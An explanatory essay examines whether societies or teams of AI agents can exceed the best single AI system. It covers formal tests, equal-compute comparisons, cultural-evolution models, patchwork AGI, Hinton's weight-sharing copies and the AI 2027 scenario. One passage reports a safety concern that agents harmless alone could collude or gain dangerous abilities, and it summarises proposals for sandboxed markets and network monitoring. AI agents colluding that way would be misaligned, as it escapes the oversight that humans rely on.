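# Can a society of AI agents be more capable than any single AI system?

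## What it means for a group of AI agents to exceed any single system

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to read and write in small units called tokens. On its own, it answers a question and stops. Developers now also connect models to search engines, files and other software, and to one another so that they can divide a task, check each other's work or share what they find. Researchers disagree about whether such a group can do more than the best single AI system. Part of the disagreement comes from loose wording, because a group can outperform each of its members and still do worse than a better model working alone.

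### Agents, teams and societies

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Willison (2025) defines an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model receives a task and a list of tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code, and writes a request to use one of them. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to a running record. The model then reads the updated record and chooses its next step. The loop ends when the agent reaches the goal or meets another stopping condition.

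Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop as three equations. At step t the agent applies a decision rule π to its history h and gets an action α; the environment E returns an observation o; the agent appends both to the history:

α(t) = π(h(t)),  o(t) = E(α(t)),  h(t+1) = h(t) + (α(t), o(t))

A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once (its context window), so the software cuts the history when it exceeds that length. Much of the interest in groups comes from this limit, since each additional agent has its own context window.

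A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that exchange messages or share a workspace. Kim and colleagues describe such a system by its agents, the environment they act in, who can send messages to whom, and a policy for combining the results and deciding when to stop. They count an agent that criticises and revises its own work as a single agent, because all of its reasoning runs through one loop. Their experiments cover five arrangements, from a single agent to a team with both a coordinator and direct links between members.

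The orchestrator in such a team is the agent that splits a task, hands out the parts and combines the results. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes one in commercial use. A lead agent reads the user's question, writes a plan and saves it outside its context window. It then starts several subagents, typically three to five, and gives each an objective, an output format and the boundaries of its part. The subagents search the web in parallel and send back condensed findings, and the lead agent decides whether to write the answer or send out more searches. Anthropic's engineers asked the system for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The system found them by dividing the work among subagents, while a single agent that searched step by step did not find them.

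An agent society is a large multi-agent system in which nobody assigns the agents their roles or partners. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trace a path from single agents through designed teams to agent societies. Early societies were simulations, such as a virtual town of 25 agents in 2023. On MoltBook, a social media platform for AI agents, more than two million members post, comment and react to one another. Li and colleagues list four marks of such a society: autonomy (the agents start and answer conversations without a script), scale (there are enough agents for group behaviour to appear), interactivity (they can respond to each other over several turns) and observability (logs record everything they do). Observability matters mainly to the people who study a society. Unlike in Anthropic's research system, no agent on MoltBook has to read or answer any other.

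### The formal test

Collective capability is what a group of agents achieves together, measured on the same scale as a single agent. Li and colleagues turn the idea of a group that surpasses its members into an inequality. Let f_i(x) be the output of agent i when it works alone on a problem x. Let g be the output of the group, which depends on the n agents and on the interaction structure I, meaning the way in which they exchange information. The group shows collective intelligence when

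g(f_1, …, f_n, I) > max f_i(x)

where the maximum runs over all the members. In words, the group must do better than its best member does alone. Adding members does not by itself help a group to pass, and neither does improving them, because the best member's score may rise as fast as the group's. Agents that never read each other's output are just n separate agents, however able each one is. MoltBook's population failed the test, scoring far below a single leading model on hard exam questions.

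Li and colleagues add that the group must manage this without a hierarchy or protocol set in advance. That condition suits their subject, spontaneous cooperation, but it would exclude Anthropic's research system by definition. Without the condition, the inequality still holds as a definition and applies to both designed teams and open societies.

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the same standard from the psychology of human teams, which distinguishes weak synergy (the team beats its average member) from strong synergy (the team matches or beats its best member). If one agent scores 40 and another 80, a team score of 65 counts as weak synergy, but the better agent would have done better alone. In the paper's experiments, teams of four models discussed test questions for four rounds and then voted. On five benchmarks, the teams scored between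 6.3% and 41.1% lower than their best member.

*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses notation from game theory, in which v(S) is the value that a set of players S can obtain. Its condition for a pair is v({1,2}) ≥ max(v({1}), v({2})), meaning that the two together must do at least as well as the better one alone. Game theorists often use a stricter condition, superadditivity, which requires two players together to obtain at least the sum of what each obtains alone. Superadditivity makes sense for money but little sense for an exam, because two agents that each score 55 out of 100 cannot score 110 together.

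Whether a pair of agents outperforms one agent working alone depends on which facts the single agent has. Sun and colleagues give each of two agents half of the facts in a problem, so that neither half is enough to find the answer. Almost any pair that communicates would beat an agent that sees only its own half, so they compare the pair with one copy of the same model that sees all the facts. They call the difference in score the collaboration tax. This comparison is fair when one agent could have held all the information. When privacy keeps the facts apart, or they don't fit in one context window, no single agent can see them all, and a pair may still be the best option available despite the collaboration tax.

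### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

The formal test compares a group with its best member. It shows whether interaction adds anything to the abilities already in the group, but it ignores the resources used. In Anthropic's post, a group with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on the company's internal research test. But Anthropic also reports that an agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so a group uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The group beat its strongest member, but we can't tell from the 90.2% figure how much of the gain came from teamwork and how much from using more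 tokens.

An equal-compute comparison separates the two by giving the group and a single agent the same amount of computation. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose a ratio for it, the collaboration gain:

Γ = Φ_M / Φ_S

Φ_M is the performance of the multi-agent system, and Φ_S is the best result a single agent can achieve with the same total budget. A ratio Φ_M/Φ_S above 1 indicates a gain from collaboration. Fan and colleagues call a ratio of 1 or below "mere resource accumulation". Φ_S has to be the best single-agent result because a researcher who gives the single agent a large budget but a poor strategy for spending it will overstate the gain from collaboration.

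There is also no single accepted unit for the budget. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) hold constant the number of tokens used for intermediate reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers. Kim and colleagues match the total number of passes through the agent loop, so a single agent gets more passes than each member of a team. A group could match a single agent on one of these measures and use more on the other. Token counts also don't measure time. Anthropic reports that running subagents and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries.

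A strongest-system comparison sets the group against the best single system that exists, whether or not that system belongs to the group or resembles its members. This is the comparison that matters to someone who wants the most capable AI available, whatever its design. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) comes close to making it. The study pairs an orchestrator with a few small specialised agents and reports that such teams can outperform substantially larger single models on tests that rely heavily on tools, even when the large model has the tools too. However, a much larger model is not necessarily the strongest in existence, and any such result may stop holding when a stronger model is released. If the strongest model is itself a member of the group, beating the best member is the same as beating the strongest system.

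A group of agents can outscore every member on a whole exam without outscoring its best member in any subject. For example, an exam has equal numbers of chemistry and biology questions. Agent A scores 90 in chemistry and 20 in biology, and agent B scores 20 in chemistry and 90 in biology, so each averages 55. If every question goes to the agent that is stronger in its subject, the pair scores 90.

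- Against its best member the pair wins by 90 to 55.
- Against A with double the computation it wins by, say, 90 to 60. More time lets A correct some slips, but it does not teach A much biology. The collaboration gain Γ is 90/60, or 1.5.
- Against a stronger single model that scores 92 in both subjects, the pair loses.

Had the stronger model scored 88, the pair would have won all three comparisons without any change in the pair itself.

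The pair scores 35 points more than either member only because each question goes to the member who knows the subject. If each question went to A or B at random, the expected score would be 55 again. In the example the subject is obvious from the question, but agents in a real group have to work out which member is the expert and then defer to it. Pappu and colleagues found that their teams fell short of the expert even when the prompt named the expert.

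The example also shows that the formal test can be applied to each question or to the whole exam. On any single question, the pair gives the answer its better member would have given, so it can only tie that member. It outscores both members over the whole exam because neither is good at everything. Pappu and colleagues compute the ceiling for this kind of gain, which is the score of a team that always uses a correct answer if at least one member has it. To exceed that ceiling, agents must produce answers that none of them had, for instance by combining A's chemistry with B's biology to answer a question about enzymes that neither could answer alone. A group that only routes questions can answer a wider range of them than any one member, but it can't answer a question that is beyond all of its members.

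### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction between three kinds of system far beyond present human ability. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*, a speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

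Bostrom's collective superintelligence must vastly outperform every existing system, including human organisations, across many general domains. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* describes corporations as the nearest present-day case but says they still fall short. Two agents that split a chemistry and biology exam between them can pass the formal test while falling far short of Bostrom's standard.

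Bostrom held that the three forms suit different tasks at first but could each eventually lead to the others. The guide's notes argue that a comparably fast single mind can do whatever a collective can, at least as well. A group needs a task that splits into parallel parts, communication between the parts adds overhead, and the group cannot finish any one part as quickly as a faster mind could. Someone who thinks ten times as fast finds a fact online in a tenth of the time, while ten people at ordinary speed find it only a little sooner than one. One possible exception is a group's variety of knowledge and approaches, but the notes argue that a single fast system could try varied approaches one after another. That works for approaches the system can think of but not for knowledge it lacks, which is why doubling A's computation in the example added only five points.

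Groups of digital minds have some advantages over human groups. People can copy the minds at will, the copies could have well-aligned goals, and some kinds could share memories directly. Such a group would avoid some of the usual problems of teamwork, though exact copies would also bring less variety to it.

### Three views and five questions

One view is that intelligence has always grown through societies, so many different agents interacting will achieve more than any one mind. Another is that the strongest collective will consist of copies of a single capable model that share their skills, their goals and what they learn. A third view, contrary to both, is that one strong system with access to the whole problem outperforms a group, because messages between agents use computation and lose information.

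These views part on five questions:

- Does a group still win when a single agent gets the same computing budget?
- Do the agents' mistakes cancel out, or do they spread, especially when the errors are correlated, meaning that different agents tend to go wrong on the same questions?
- Do agents in an open society build on one another's discoveries?
- Does trade between agents add capability that none of them has alone?
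- Do agents form coalitions, in which some of them act together and divide what they gain, and do they keep to them?

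## The case that greater intelligence comes from societies of agents

People often picture very powerful AI as a single mind that keeps improving itself. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that this picture is almost certainly wrong. The three work in a Google research group, and their essay appeared in the journal *Science*. They use "intelligence explosion" for any historical jump in what intelligent beings can do, and they expect the next one to take place in a society of people and AI agents. Their argument has five premises:

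1. Earlier jumps in intelligence came from new social units, with no upgrade to the individual brain. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the group. Language allowed each generation to keep what earlier ones had learned. Writing, law and bureaucracy then coordinated people over longer periods than any one of them took part.
2. Human intelligence is therefore already collective. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their effect on the wider economy, but the accounting system did its work all the same.
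3. Language models continue the sequence, because developers train them on the written record of human communication.
4. Good reasoning is a social process even within one mind. Models that learn to reason well begin to imitate a conversation between several people.
5. An agent can now fork, which means that it starts copies of itself, gives them different subtasks and recombines the results. A copy that meets a problem beyond its reach can start a smaller group of its own.

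Evans and colleagues conclude that developers should put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. They expect intelligence to grow like a city, through the interaction of eight billion people with a far larger number of agents.

Extending the argument from human history to AI also assumes that AI faces the limits that made humans rely on one another. Nobody can enlarge a human brain or copy knowledge straight from one brain to another, so people could become much more capable only by working together. Developers, however, can improve a single AI model by making it larger, training it for longer or letting it reason for longer. The primate example also fits the first premise badly. It rests on the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis, which holds that life in larger groups favoured the evolution of more powerful brains. More powerful brains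 are an improvement to the individual, even if social life caused it. Language, writing and institutions are better examples, and researchers have tried to measure how much such things depend on the size of a society.

### Evidence from human societies

Clarke and Heyes (2016) report in *The swashbuckling anthropologist* that Joseph Henrich credits the success of the human species more to cumulative cultural evolution than to individual intelligence. In this process, people learn a skill from others, improve it a little and pass it on, until it exceeds anything one person could have invented. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* describes whole societies as "collective brains", in which innovations don't depend on particular inventors, just as thoughts don't depend on particular neurons. How well a collective brain works depends on how much its members interact, how accurately they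 copy one another, and how varied their ideas are.

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, gave part of this idea a mathematical form. In the model, each of N people tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most of them end up less skilled than that person, but a few do better, through luck or experiment. The average skill then changes in each generation by

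Δz̄ = −α + β(ε + ln N)

Here α is how far a typical learner falls short of the person copied, β is how widely learners vary around that typical result, and ε is a constant of about 0.577. The loss α is the same at any population size N, but the gain rises with N because a larger population is more likely to contain someone who surpasses the teacher. Skill therefore grows only if N is greater than e^(α/β − ε). If α is five times β, the population needs about 83 learners to keep the skill from declining. For a harder skill, with α eight times β, it needs about 1,670. A population that shrinks from 2,000 to 500 would therefore keep the first skill but gradually lose the second.

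The equation also implies diminishing returns from adding people. The rate of improvement depends on the logarithm of N, so growth from 1,000 to 2,000 people raises it no more than growth from 10 to 20.

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items, while mainlanders across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape, an archaeological site in Tasmania, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by 3 to 1 seven thousand years ago and by 15 to 1 four thousand years ago, and bone tools disappeared soon afterwards. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Kline and Boyd (2010) looked for the same pattern across ten Pacific island groups at the time of early European contact. They scored fishing tools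 by the number of working parts, counting a stick for prying clams off a reef as 1 and a baited crab trap as 16, and found that islands with small populations had simpler tools.

Other researchers dispute both the model and the evidence. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, pointed out that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents, and that the link with population size disappears if they learn only from their parents. They found that the bone point is the only kind of artefact Tasmanians certainly stopped making, and that it was easier to make than the woven baskets and seaworthy canoes they kept producing. They also counted eight studies that tested population size alongside a rival explanation, such as the risk of food shortage. Two supported the population hypothesis, but neither controlled for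 specialisation, which lets a society keep more complex skills because nobody has to learn them all. Dwight Read, in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, found that the data from Tasmania and Oceania do not support the model.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016) reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the original model already allowed for learning from parents. If people copy the most skilled person only a fraction p of the time, the right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by p. Skills then change more slowly, but the population needed to keep them stays the same unless p is zero. Their more important reply is that the theory is about the number of people who share information, while most of the negative studies used census figures for groups that were in regular contact with their neighbours. They also cite laboratory experiments in which larger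 or better-connected groups built up more skill.

Not all experiments support the hypothesis that larger populations help culture accumulate. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people folded paper planes after seeing planes from earlier participants. The planes improved over the generations when each person saw one earlier plane, but not when each saw two or four. People in those larger groups had better planes to copy, but perhaps had too much to keep in mind. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size* calls the hypothesis highly debated and notes that it may hold better for farming societies than for hunter-gatherers.

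The human record therefore supports fairly well the claim that connected people can accumulate skills beyond any individual's, but it supports much more weakly the claim that larger populations are more capable. The same distinction applies to agents. MoltBook is very large, but if few of its members learn from what the others post, its effective population in Henrich's sense is small. The mechanism may also work differently in software. When an agent copies a program exactly, nothing is lost, so α is zero, but β is also zero because exact copying produces no accidental improvements. Any improvement has to come from agents that deliberately try something new. When agents learn from each other's written reports, copying is imperfect and the model fits better. The paper-plane result may then matter too, because a context window can fill up like a person's memory.

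Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups*, found that groups that do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others, much as individuals do on intelligence tests. The researchers randomly assigned 699 people to 192 groups of two to five, which worked on puzzles, negotiations, moral decisions and brainstorming. A group's general ability correlated with how well members read each other's feelings, how evenly they took turns in conversation, and the proportion of women. It was not strongly correlated with the average intelligence of the group's members or the intelligence of its most intelligent member.

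This supports Evans and colleagues' view that a group's organisation matters separately from its members' ability. But the study compares groups with other groups, so it does not show that a group outperforms its best member, which the formal test of collective intelligence requires.

### A society inside one model

The evidence for the fourth premise comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, by Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), including Evans and Agüera y Arcas. They studied reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before answering. In reinforcement learning, the model tries many solutions, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

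The researchers gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models. Another language model searched the written reasoning for four features of conversation: a question followed by an answer, a change of perspective, a conflict between perspectives, and a reconciliation. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning contained questions and answers 34.5 percentage points more often than that of DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. Changes of perspective were 21.3 points more frequent. The comparisons use the same problems and adjust for the length of the reasoning, so the differences are not simply due to reasoning models writing more.

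In one chemistry problem, the judging model identified five distinct voices in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, including one that checked assumptions sceptically and one that recalled similar reactions. To test whether such judgements are accurate, Kim, Lai and colleagues gave the judging model transcripts of real debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true number. It attributed 82% of the words to the correct speaker when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four.

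A correlation between conversation and accuracy could arise because hard training produces both. Two experiments address this possibility. In one, researchers studied a smaller model that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many separate features, to find a feature that is active when speakers express surprise, as in "Oh!". They then tested the model on 1,024 problems from Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8% when the researchers strengthened the feature, and fell to 23.8% when they suppressed it. With the feature strengthened, the model also asked itself more questions and checked its work more often.

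However, a randomly chosen conversational feature beat a randomly chosen non-conversational one by only about 4 percentage points. Much of the large gain therefore seems to come from the particular feature, which may prompt the model to reconsider its answer, rather than from conversation in general.

The other experiment trained small models on Countdown with a reward for correct answers and correct formatting. Qwen-2.5-3B went from almost no correct answers to about 58%, and it began to question and contradict itself although nothing in the reward encouraged this. The researchers also prepared some models with examples of dialogue and others with examples of monologue, using the same problems and correct solutions. After 40 steps of training, Qwen scored about 38% when prepared with dialogue and 28% when prepared with monologue. For Llama-3.2-3B, the scores after 150 steps were 40% and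 about 18%. But Qwen without any preparation eventually caught up with the Qwen model prepared with dialogue, so in that case dialogue made learning faster without raising the final score.

Evans and colleagues write that conversational structure "causally accounts" for the advantage of reasoning models. This claim is stronger than the experiments support, which manipulated only small models and mainly used one arithmetic game. For the large models, the evidence is a statistical analysis of how conversation, checking and accuracy are related.

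The result also supports the case for a single system, because the whole "society" is inside one model. The voices share the same parameters, training and context window, so they make up a single agent by the definitions used so far. If disagreement improves reasoning, a single system can apparently learn to disagree with itself, without having to send messages to others. An imagined chemist inside the model adds no knowledge of chemistry that the model lacks. A real group can offer more only if its members have knowledge, tools or information that one model lacks, or if separate agents disagree more honestly than the voices in one chain of thought. Kim, Lai and colleagues decline to say whether the model contains a simulated group or is one mind simulating a group.

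### Patchwork AGI

General intelligence could also spread across many systems without any of them being general. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed an early version of this idea, called "comprehensive AI services". A service is a bounded task such as translating a text, recognising an image or designing a part. Drexler expected developers to automate more and more services, including the development of new ones. AI research also consists of tasks that people carry out, so AI would speed it up too. Improvements throughout the research process would then speed up further improvements, without any single agent having to rewrite its own program. Together, the services could do everything expected of a general AI. In Drexler's model, agents are only one kind of product, and a translation service could know a great deal about the world without having any aims beyond translating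 the next text.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to agents that find and hire one another. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. Their patchwork hypothesis is that this ability will first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone.

Division of labour among agents starts from their uneven skills. One agent may solve hard scientific problems but fail at easy tasks, while another has tools or instructions that suit it to a single field. Many kinds of agent stay in use because the most capable model is too expensive for most jobs and a cheaper specialist is often good enough. Common standards for connecting agents to tools and to each other, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, let an agent discover what others can do. Agents then begin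 to pass each task to the one best equipped for it, and to split up tasks that none can handle alone. Prices could guide this division, as the economist Friedrich Hayek argued they do in human markets.

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the result with a financial report. Agent A receives the assignment and asks agent B to search for news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trend. Agent A then combines the results into a summary that none of the four could have produced alone.

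As agents become cheaper and easier to deploy, the network grows denser and covers more kinds of task. General ability may build up slowly as a result, or it may arrive suddenly if someone introduces a better orchestrator that makes fuller use of agents already in the network. Tomašev and colleagues think it could even happen without an orchestrator, if agents borrow or buy skills directly from each other. People might also take part, for example by doing physical work that the agents commission. Because there might be no clear moment of arrival, they suggest checking whether networks routinely solve problems that no member can solve, across a wide enough range of subjects. They also suggest watching for stable clusters of closely connected agents.

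The financial example is weaker evidence for a society of agents than it looks, because the agents differ mainly in their tools. A developer could give one agent the search engine, the document parser and the ability to run code. A patchwork of agents has an advantage only where combining the tools is impractical, for instance because different companies own them and will not share them.

Single agents have also become less patchy in at least one respect. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models had a time horizon, the length of software task they can complete, of less than three hours. Measured time horizons have since grown well beyond that. The argument from cost still holds, but it implies only that groups will be cheaper, not that they will be more capable than the best single system.

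Tomašev and colleagues conclude that testing and aligning each agent separately is not enough for safety, because agents that are harmless alone could collude or gain dangerous abilities when they interact. They propose confining agents to controlled markets, which *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) calls "sandbox economies", setting minimum standards for each agent, monitoring the whole network and imposing legal liability. They also think a network may be easier to govern than a single powerful system, since overseers can observe and regulate the exchanges between its members.

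### Holme's objection: collective stupidity

The network scientist Petter Holme, in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, objects that groups have mechanisms of collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence. Academic science, for example, yields less and less for the effort people put into it. Holme raises the possibility that the two forces are now in balance. In that case, human society would have used its surplus of collective intelligence to reach the present state of knowledge, and agents trained on that knowledge would meet the same "wall of stupidity". Holme also argues more broadly that researchers should stop using human society as a guide to AI, because AI systems may soon develop in ways that have no human parallel.

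There is some evidence for such mechanisms among agents. In one test from *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), ten copies of a small reasoning model debated their answers for three rounds, and the share of questions that at least one copy answered correctly fell from 75% to 73%. The share stayed at 75% when each copy revised its answers alone. The loss is small, but it means debate removed correct answers the group already had.

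The best reply is that Evans and colleagues want designers to build in disagreement, for instance by making one agent a devil's advocate, and to run several lines of discussion in parallel before bringing them together. They do not expect good results from interaction alone. Their model is the courtroom, which works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. Human groups also think well under some rules and badly under others, so how intelligent or stupid a group is depends partly on its rules.

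This reply narrows the original claim. If a society of agents needs carefully designed roles to avoid collective stupidity, its intelligence comes partly from the designers, and a population left to organise itself may never achieve that intelligence. The reply also does not answer Holme's complaint about analogies. Courtrooms developed to deal with human weaknesses, such as partiality towards friends. Agents may need institutions suited to their own weaknesses, and only experiments with agents can show which institutions work.

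### What this view predicts

If greater intelligence comes from societies, a fixed set of models should become more capable when given better institutions. Humans developed law and modern science without a change in their brains, and agents should likewise be able to advance between model releases. Someone who thinks a single strong system can do just as well would expect better institutions to add little when the amount of computing is held equal.

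On this view, a group of identical agents should also improve if some of them are replaced with agents that have different training and slightly lower scores, provided that the group has a good way to settle disagreements. Those who favour copies of one capable model would expect the group to get worse, because the new agents are weaker and harder to coordinate.

The patchwork hypothesis predicts that a network will pass a broad test of human-level ability while each of its members still fails some part of the test. On the other two views, a single general model will come first. If one does, the patchwork hypothesis is wrong about how AGI begins, though a society that includes the new model might later surpass that model.

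## The case that copies of one model form the strongest collective

In Henrich's model of culture, most learners fall short of the person they copy, so a society has to work just to keep the skills it already has. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argues in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023) that identical digital models largely escape this problem. A brain is analog hardware, and what it learns depends on its own quirks, so the knowledge dies with it. Another brain can acquire that knowledge only by learning to imitate what the first one says and does, which takes years of education. A digital model is a long list of numbers called weights, which set the strength of the connections in its network. Any suitable computer can run a model with the same weights, so thousands of copies can study thousands of different datasets and pool the results.

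Hinton used to think that making AI more like the brain would make it smarter. In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, he describes realising that digital models already had something "much better than our brains" in this way of sharing.

### How copies pool what they learn

All the copies start with the same weights. Each one reads different data and computes how its weights should change to do better on that data. The copies then exchange these proposed changes, and every copy applies the average. If there are K copies with weights w, and copy k proposes the change Δ_k, then

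w(t+1) = w(t) + (Δ_1 + … + Δ_K) / K

Suppose one copy trains on chemistry and another on law, and one weight is 0.50 in both. The chemistry training would raise that weight by 0.04, and the law training would lower it by 0.01. The average change is a rise of 0.015, so both copies now have 0.515. After many rounds of averaging across all the weights, the law copy has gained knowledge of chemistry without training on chemistry texts itself. *Hinton: language as a modelling medium and mortal computation*, a set of notes on a lecture, gives a larger example in which 10,000 copies each take a different course and afterwards all of them know all the courses.

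The method works only if the copies start from the same weights. In two networks trained separately, the weight in a given position may serve a different function in each, so averaging them would usually destroy what both had learned. Hinton's argument therefore applies only to copies of one model, not to a mixed society of agents.

Developers already train large models in roughly this way, with many chips each processing part of the data to produce one model. After each exchange the copies are identical again, so the group holds no knowledge that a single copy lacks, and pooled learning alone cannot make it pass the formal test of beating its best member. Hinton has explained how one digital model can acquire far more knowledge than any person, but a group of copies can outdo a single copy only through the work they then do in parallel.

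### How much information the copies exchange

The lecture notes put human speech at about 100 bits per sentence, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton describes copies with a trillion connections exchanging "of the order of a trillion bits", which would equal 10 billion sentences. A person who spoke one sentence every five seconds, without sleeping, would need about 1,600 years to say them. Computers often store a connection's weight in 16 bits, which would raise the exchange to 16 trillion bits, or 160 billion sentences.

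These figures overstate what the copies learn, because an update's size depends on the number of weights, not on how much the sender learned. A copy that has read one sentence sends an update as large as one from a copy that has read a library. The other copies have the same weights and the same rule for computing updates, so they cannot get more information from the update than from the original data. If a copy reads a million tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, each token carries at most 16.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 100,000), so the copy takes in at most 16.6 million bits. That is about a millionth of the 16 trillion bits it sends. Averaging also dilutes what each copy contributes, since when 10,000 copies study unrelated subjects, each copy's update is divided by 10,000.

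In an interview with Scott Pelley, reproduced by Digital Scholarship, Hinton also argues that digital learning is superior to the brain's. The biggest chatbots have about a trillion connections and the brain has about 100 trillion, yet the chatbots know far more. But a chatbot has read far more than anyone could in a lifetime, so its advantage may come mostly from the amount of experience that copies can gather in parallel. A person may still learn more from each example.

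### Copying workers and managers

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, applies the idea of copying to organisations. He imagines a company in which AI does every job, at a time when AI can do almost anything a person can. He is only "25% sure" that this picture is roughly right.

A company that wants a second outstanding engineer today has to find one or spend years training one. Once it has an AI engineer of that standard, it can add another for only the cost of the computation needed to run it. It can also afford to spend much more on training the original, because the cost is spread across all the copies. If it runs 100,000 copies, $1 billion of training comes to $10,000 per copy. The company can copy whole teams too, including the working habits that made them succeed.

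Patel expects management to change even more. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot follow the work of some 200,000 employees, so he relies on summaries and filtered reports. Copies of an AI Pichai could replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers, review every change to the code and report to a central model that Patel calls "mega-Sundar". Less information would be lost between departments, because the managers in sales and engineering would have the same background knowledge and judgement of what matters. Patel also expects the copies to exchange their internal numerical representations directly instead of putting them into words, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again".

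Easier communication would also let firms grow. Patel draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who held that firms exist because some work costs less to organise inside a company than to buy on the market. If copies coordinate very easily, it makes sense for a firm to do more of its work internally. A successful firm of AI copies could also reproduce itself whole, which human firms cannot do because nobody can copy their staff. Patel still expects markets to matter, because a very large firm's internal plans can drift from reality unless profits and losses correct them.

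Patel expects the copies to specialise, but specialised copies no longer have the same weights, and simple averaging works less well the more those weights diverge. Patel suggests that the central model could instead absorb knowledge through written summaries, shared internal representations or direct edits to its weights. In a footnote, Patel wonders whether copies should keep communicating in tokens after all, because a narrow channel forces the sender to compress information into an insight.

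The essay compares firms of AIs with firms of people, and the advantages of copying there are hard to dispute. It gives much less reason to think that copies would beat a mixed group of equally able models, or one model that worked on the same problem for longer. A copied engineer is only as good as the original, so copying lets a company do more engineering but not necessarily solve harder problems.

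### A company of copies in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how such a company might develop. In the scenario, a fictional leading AI developer called OpenBrain uses its own models to do AI research. From January 2027, OpenBrain updates the weights of its model Agent-2 every day, using data that the previous day's version generated. This is a fast form of shared learning, since all copies soon benefit from what some of them did. By June, copies of Agent-3 form something like a corporation inside OpenBrain, with its own divisions and managers.

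| Date in the scenario | Model | Copies | Speed of algorithmic progress, compared with no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 200,000 | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 250,000 | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 300,000 | 50 times |

The March workforce equals 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at 30 times human speed. That is the labour of 1.5 million people, yet the rate of progress only quadruples, because programming is only part of research and experiments also need computing power. Between June and September, the number of copies rises by a fifth while the rate of progress rises fivefold. Even in this scenario, which is known for its large numbers of copies, most of that gain comes from making the model better and faster rather than from adding copies.

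On this account, the copies also have to learn to cooperate, even though their weights are identical. Large organisations of Agent-2 copies are "not very effective", and OpenBrain trains Agent-3 on research problems that a thousand copies have to solve together.

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have changed several times. At publication, they gave 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI, although the median estimates were somewhat later. In July 2025 the median date for a superhuman programmer moved a year and a half later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Kokotajlo's median for full automation of programming at a leading company then moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

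In the latest and sharpest revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR, from which they infer that AI has made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. That would put the real world five months ahead of the scenario. METR itself would not be surprised if progress from all causes were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate.

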